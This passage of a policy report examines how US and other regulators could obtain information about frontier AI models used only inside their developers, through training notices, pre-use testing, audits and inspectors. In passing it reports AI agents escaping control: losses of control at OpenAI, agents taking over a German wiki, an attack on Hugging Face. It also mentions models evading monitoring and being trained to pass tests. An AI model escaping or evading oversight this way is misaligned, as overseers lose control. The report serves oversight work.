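Reviewing the first 1,000 logs would take 50 hours at three minutes each. The company could no longer plausibly complain about the burden, and either authority could ask for more logs if it found an unreported escape in the sample.

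## How could regulators' information powers be extended to internal use?

The US government has required developers to report on unreleased models once before. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful AI models. The duty depended on training rather than release, so it could cover a model that its developer meant to use only internally.

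### The 2023 order and the reporting rule

Under the order, as the Federal Register (2024) sets it out, companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model weights, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour;
- other matters affecting the models' safety or national security.

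The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a rule that would have made reporting quarterly. Companies would have reported any training run of more than 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days.

Suppose the company in the running example began training its model on 1 March 2026, finished 90 days later and gave the model to its staff on 1 June. If it had planned the training run by the previous autumn, its notice would have been due on 15 October 2025, and officials would have known about the model more than seven months before staff used it. New York, by contrast, will probably receive its first summary from the company on 30 April 2027, and that summary need not name the model.

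Companies would also have reported computing clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, which would have helped officials check the notices. A cluster at that threshold, running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, would take about 87 days to train the example model. If a company had acquired such a cluster but reported no training, the Bureau could have asked what the cluster was for.

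A weakness of the proposal, though, was that training a model triggered the notice but using it did not. If the example company had trained nothing else of that size and acquired no new cluster, it could have filed seven quarterly statements that it had nothing to report and then stopped, even if its staff relied on the model more every month.

The quarterly duty never took effect. The Bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left in place the law behind it, the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", take sworn testimony and inspect a company's premises. A president could therefore order similar reports again without new legislation.

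The Act lets officials use this power only when they need the information to administer or enforce a law about industry's ability to support national defence. The Bureau argued that military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly contain AI, so the government must know whether the models are available, reliable and secure. This argument is stronger for a model that a defence contractor might buy than for one that only writes code for its developer. The Bureau could reply that the Act allows studies of what US industry can do, and that these studies should include its strongest models. The rule never applied, so no company had to test the point in court.

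The reporting power also expires unless Congress renews it. It is not among the few sections that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as having no expiry date. According to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a pending bill would add five years. Congress has probably extended the Act, because the government has continued to rely on it since that date. President Trump invoked it in October to spend $150 million on fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. In November the Bureau and the Department of War announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers, according to a listing on Newsroom America. Neither report names an extending law.

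### What current laws miss

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the EU, California and New York laws with a US Senate bill. They found three gaps:

- It is often unclear whether a law covers a model that never leaves the company.
- Companies assess models at fixed times, but an internal model can change every day.
- Regulators do not know which internal models exist, so they do not know what to ask for.

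Kwon and Casper describe regulators' lack of knowledge as circular, because a regulator may need a company's information to show that it has the authority to demand that information. This describes the position of a company with no products on sale quite well, but is somewhat overstated for a company that sells other models. The EU AI Office can ask what an unreleased model contributes to those products, and California's attorney general can probably subpoena a list of frontier models in use.

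### Duties that begin with training

A training threshold avoids most arguments about whether a company has "deployed" a model or placed it on the market. The main bill in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department to develop or operate a frontier model.

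The registration would cover owners, offices and contacts, as in New York, but not models. Commerce would have a contact at the developer but would not know that the example model existed. Legislators could solve this by also requiring developers to give notice of planned training, as in the 2024 proposal.

The FRONTIER Act's text bases obligations on computing, revenue and spending thresholds, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes them as depending on what a system can do. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with 5×10^25 operations, the bill would not cover it.

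Another House bill, introduced on 25 June 2026, would make developers report models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A reporting duty triggered by capability could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But a company discovers such an ability only if it looks for it, and Kwon and Casper warn that companies could train models to pass the tests. Using a compute threshold to require notice and a capability trigger for closer scrutiny would probably work better than using either one for both.

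### Notice before major internal use

A duty to give notice before internal use would deal with the weakness in the 2024 proposal. Kwon and Casper suggest basing obligations on whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. A notice sent 30 days before the example model's first working day would have reached the regulator on 2 May 2026. It could have named the model and described its planned uses, its access to the company's systems, and the safeguards staff had switched off.

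The company would decide when its use became "major", so it could describe six months of daily coding as an extended experiment. Kwon and Casper offer an alternative that is easier to verify, a limit on the total computing a company uses to run a model.

Such a limit might be set at 10^24 operations. Processing one token (a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word) takes roughly two operations for each of a model's parameters, or 10^12 operations for a model with 500 billion parameters. The limit would then allow a trillion tokens. If the example company's staff and agents used 20 billion tokens a day, the company would have to give notice after 50 days. The limit would measure the scale of use better than its danger, because it would treat a million meeting summaries the same as a million changes to security software.

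The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to explain in its published framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, but would not require it to report each decision.

### Full risk assessments

Kwon and Casper also suggest building on California's quarterly summaries of internal-use risk by requiring companies to submit the data and methods behind them. If a company reported that a model posed a low risk of cyberattack, officials could then find out that the company had run only ten tests, or that two of the five assessors had disagreed.

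The FRONTIER Act would partly extend regulators' information powers to internal use. Large developers would have to send Commerce a summary of their internal-use risks at least every three months, unless Commerce agreed to another schedule. They would also have to send it an unredacted copy of any safety document they redacted for publication. New York's legislators removed similar access from the RAISE Act. An independent auditor with access to the developer's records, staff and systems would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework.

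Officials would get much more information from "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. These companies would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, including for internal use. The verifier would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months. Commerce could obtain the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, and order an extra assessment at any time.

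The example company would probably not be large enough. It earned $2 billion last year, so it would need to have earned more than $3 billion over the previous two years. Commerce would therefore receive summaries of the example model's risks but have no stated right to the full assessments. Legislators could give Commerce a right to request the full assessments from every large developer, even if only the biggest companies had to hire a verifier.

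The bill would also widen incident reporting by requiring developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would very likely have qualified, and many of the more than 80 losses of control that California attributes to OpenAI might have too. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent that its staff were able to switch off.

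A company that filed such a report 30 days late could face a penalty of up to $30 million, because the bill counts each day as a separate violation, punishable by up to $1 million. In New York, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million in total.

If officials can read full assessments, staff may write down fewer of their doubts. The bill partly addresses this by letting Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could include the tests a company must run and record.

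### Testing before internal use

A company's documents show a regulator only what the company looked for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy obtain a developer's code, training data and model weights for evaluation. According to Kwon and Casper, the duty to cooperate could cover internal models, but the bill's ban on deployment without compliance applies only when a model leaves its developer's custody. They conclude that a company could run a powerful internal model for years without the government finding out.

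To close that gap for the example model, the bill would need to require the company to offer the model for testing before 1 June. Officials could then learn how well it hacks or evades monitoring even if the company's own tests were poor. Medicine has a precedent, since companies must submit their trial plans to the US regulator before they test a drug on people.

Testing before use works less well when a model keeps changing. If an evaluation took six weeks and the company updated the model every week, the results would apply to a version six updates old. Officials might do better to test the model once before staff rely on it, and again after a significant change. Kwon and Casper suggest triggers such as a newly discovered ability to deceive, a new high-stakes use or a pattern of incidents.

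The Trump administration has preferred voluntary testing. Shortly before the House draft appeared in June 2026, the president signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Mollenkamp reported. By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger approach, with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Officials would need test results to use a blocking power well, so such a bill would need an information power too.

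### Inspectors on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data. Kwon and Casper contrast this with AI and suggest milder versions, such as keeping records of every change to an internal model for regulators to inspect periodically.

Resident government inspectors, like bank examiners, could find problems the company had missed, such as OpenAI's agents taking over the German wiki. They would not need the company's continuing consent, unlike the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

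Resident inspection is feasible only for a few companies. In 2024 the Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds. Placing two inspectors at each of 15 companies would take 30 people, nearly as many as the EU AI Office had in its whole evaluation unit in July 2026.

The table shows what each design would have given a regulator about the example model, assuming the dates above.

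| Design | What the regulator receives | When | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of planned training | The planned run, then answers about security and tests | From 15 October 2025 | Growing use after training ends |
| Notice before internal use | The model's name, planned uses and access to systems | 2 May 2026 | Use that the company calls research |
| Full assessments on request | Test scores, methods and disagreements | Once the company has assessed the model | Risks the company did not assess |
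| Testing before internal use | Officials' own test results | Before 1 June 2026 | Later changes to the model |
| Resident inspectors | Logs, staff explanations and daily practice | Continuously | Problems in logs they do not read or understand |

Requiring developers to notify regulators of training, and giving regulators a right to obtain full assessments, would probably achieve the most for the least money. Regulators would then know that a model exists and could ask for the evidence about its risks, without having to run tests themselves.

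### What the developers want

After the incidents of summer 2026, the two companies most involved called for binding federal rules. On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. It later backed the FRONTIER Act's independent audit requirement but not the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

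CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported in October that Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, they would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

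The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would give the government more power. It would require verifiers to send Commerce regular reports even when they found nothing urgent, and it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend internal use without asking a judge first. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the House bill.

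Both companies' support weakens the claim that outside scrutiny would make frontier research unworkable. But the companies have a stake in these proposals, because Anthropic's draft, like the FRONTIER Act, would override some state laws.

Neither the House bill nor the Senate draft had become law by early December. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act, had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to Saxena. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced. Congress is also considering an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require some developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). This requirement would make models easier to control, but it is not mainly an information power.

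### Would it burden research?

The Bureau estimated that complying with its quarterly rule would take the companies it covered a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. That is a trivial amount of work for a company that can afford a 10^26-operation training run.

The estimate covers only notices and answers, and no one could compare it with actual costs because the rule never took effect. Testing before internal use would cost far more, especially if engineers had to wait for approval. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that badly written rules could discourage useful experiments. Legislators can limit that risk by asking mostly for documents that companies already produce and reserving mandatory testing for models with dangerous abilities.

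### Could regulators keep the information safe?

The risk of leaks is greater for an internal model, which may be more valuable to thieves than anything the company sells. But Kwon and Casper point out that competition gives companies an incentive to skimp on security, so this risk is also a reason for someone to check their precautions.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could make auditors work on its premises and stop them from copying documents or taking notes. The bill would also exempt verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests. It is harder to judge how well Commerce would protect the unredacted documents it received, because the office that would hold them does not exist yet.

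### Who would read the reports?

AI Act negotiator Brando Benifei told Soares that even the EU AI Office needs more resources and technical expertise. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on private verifiers paid by developers.

That might attract specialists whom a government salary would not, but it would not create more of them. The bill seems to allow for a shortage. Very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first one with spare capacity, and Congress's audit office would report annually on whether there were enough verifiers. Nobody yet knows how many organisations could qualify and prove their independence from the industry. Requiring notices and existing assessments would take fewer experts than testing or inspection, which is another reason to start with them.

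### Can a law define internal use?

Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, but legislators do not need one definition for every duty. They could require notice for any model above the training threshold, however the company uses it, since an unnecessary notice is a small burden. Mandatory testing would need a narrower definition, because an unnecessary test could delay harmless work for weeks. That definition could cover models that can change production software, start training runs or operate without the safeguards used on public products. Companies would still dispute borderline cases, but the regulator would already know about the model from the notice and could challenge them.

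### Do regulators already have enough power?

A European Commission spokesperson, asked in September about calls to slow AI development, said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards, according to Soares. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives some support to the view that existing law is enough. It examined more than 20 legal texts for wording that could already cover internal use "under specific interpretations". But a regulator that relies on a disputed interpretation may have to defend it in court before it sees the documents.

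California provides better evidence for the Commission's view. Its attorney general used an ordinary subpoena to investigate OpenAI's losses of control, but only in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public. If the example company's model caused no visible harm, he might never have a reason to ask about it.

It is much less certain that earlier information would prevent accidents. Suppose a regulator had asked OpenAI in June 2026 how it kept its test agents away from the internet. An expert might have spotted the weakness or accepted a confident but wrong answer. No government has yet collected detailed reports on internal use for long enough to show which is more likely.
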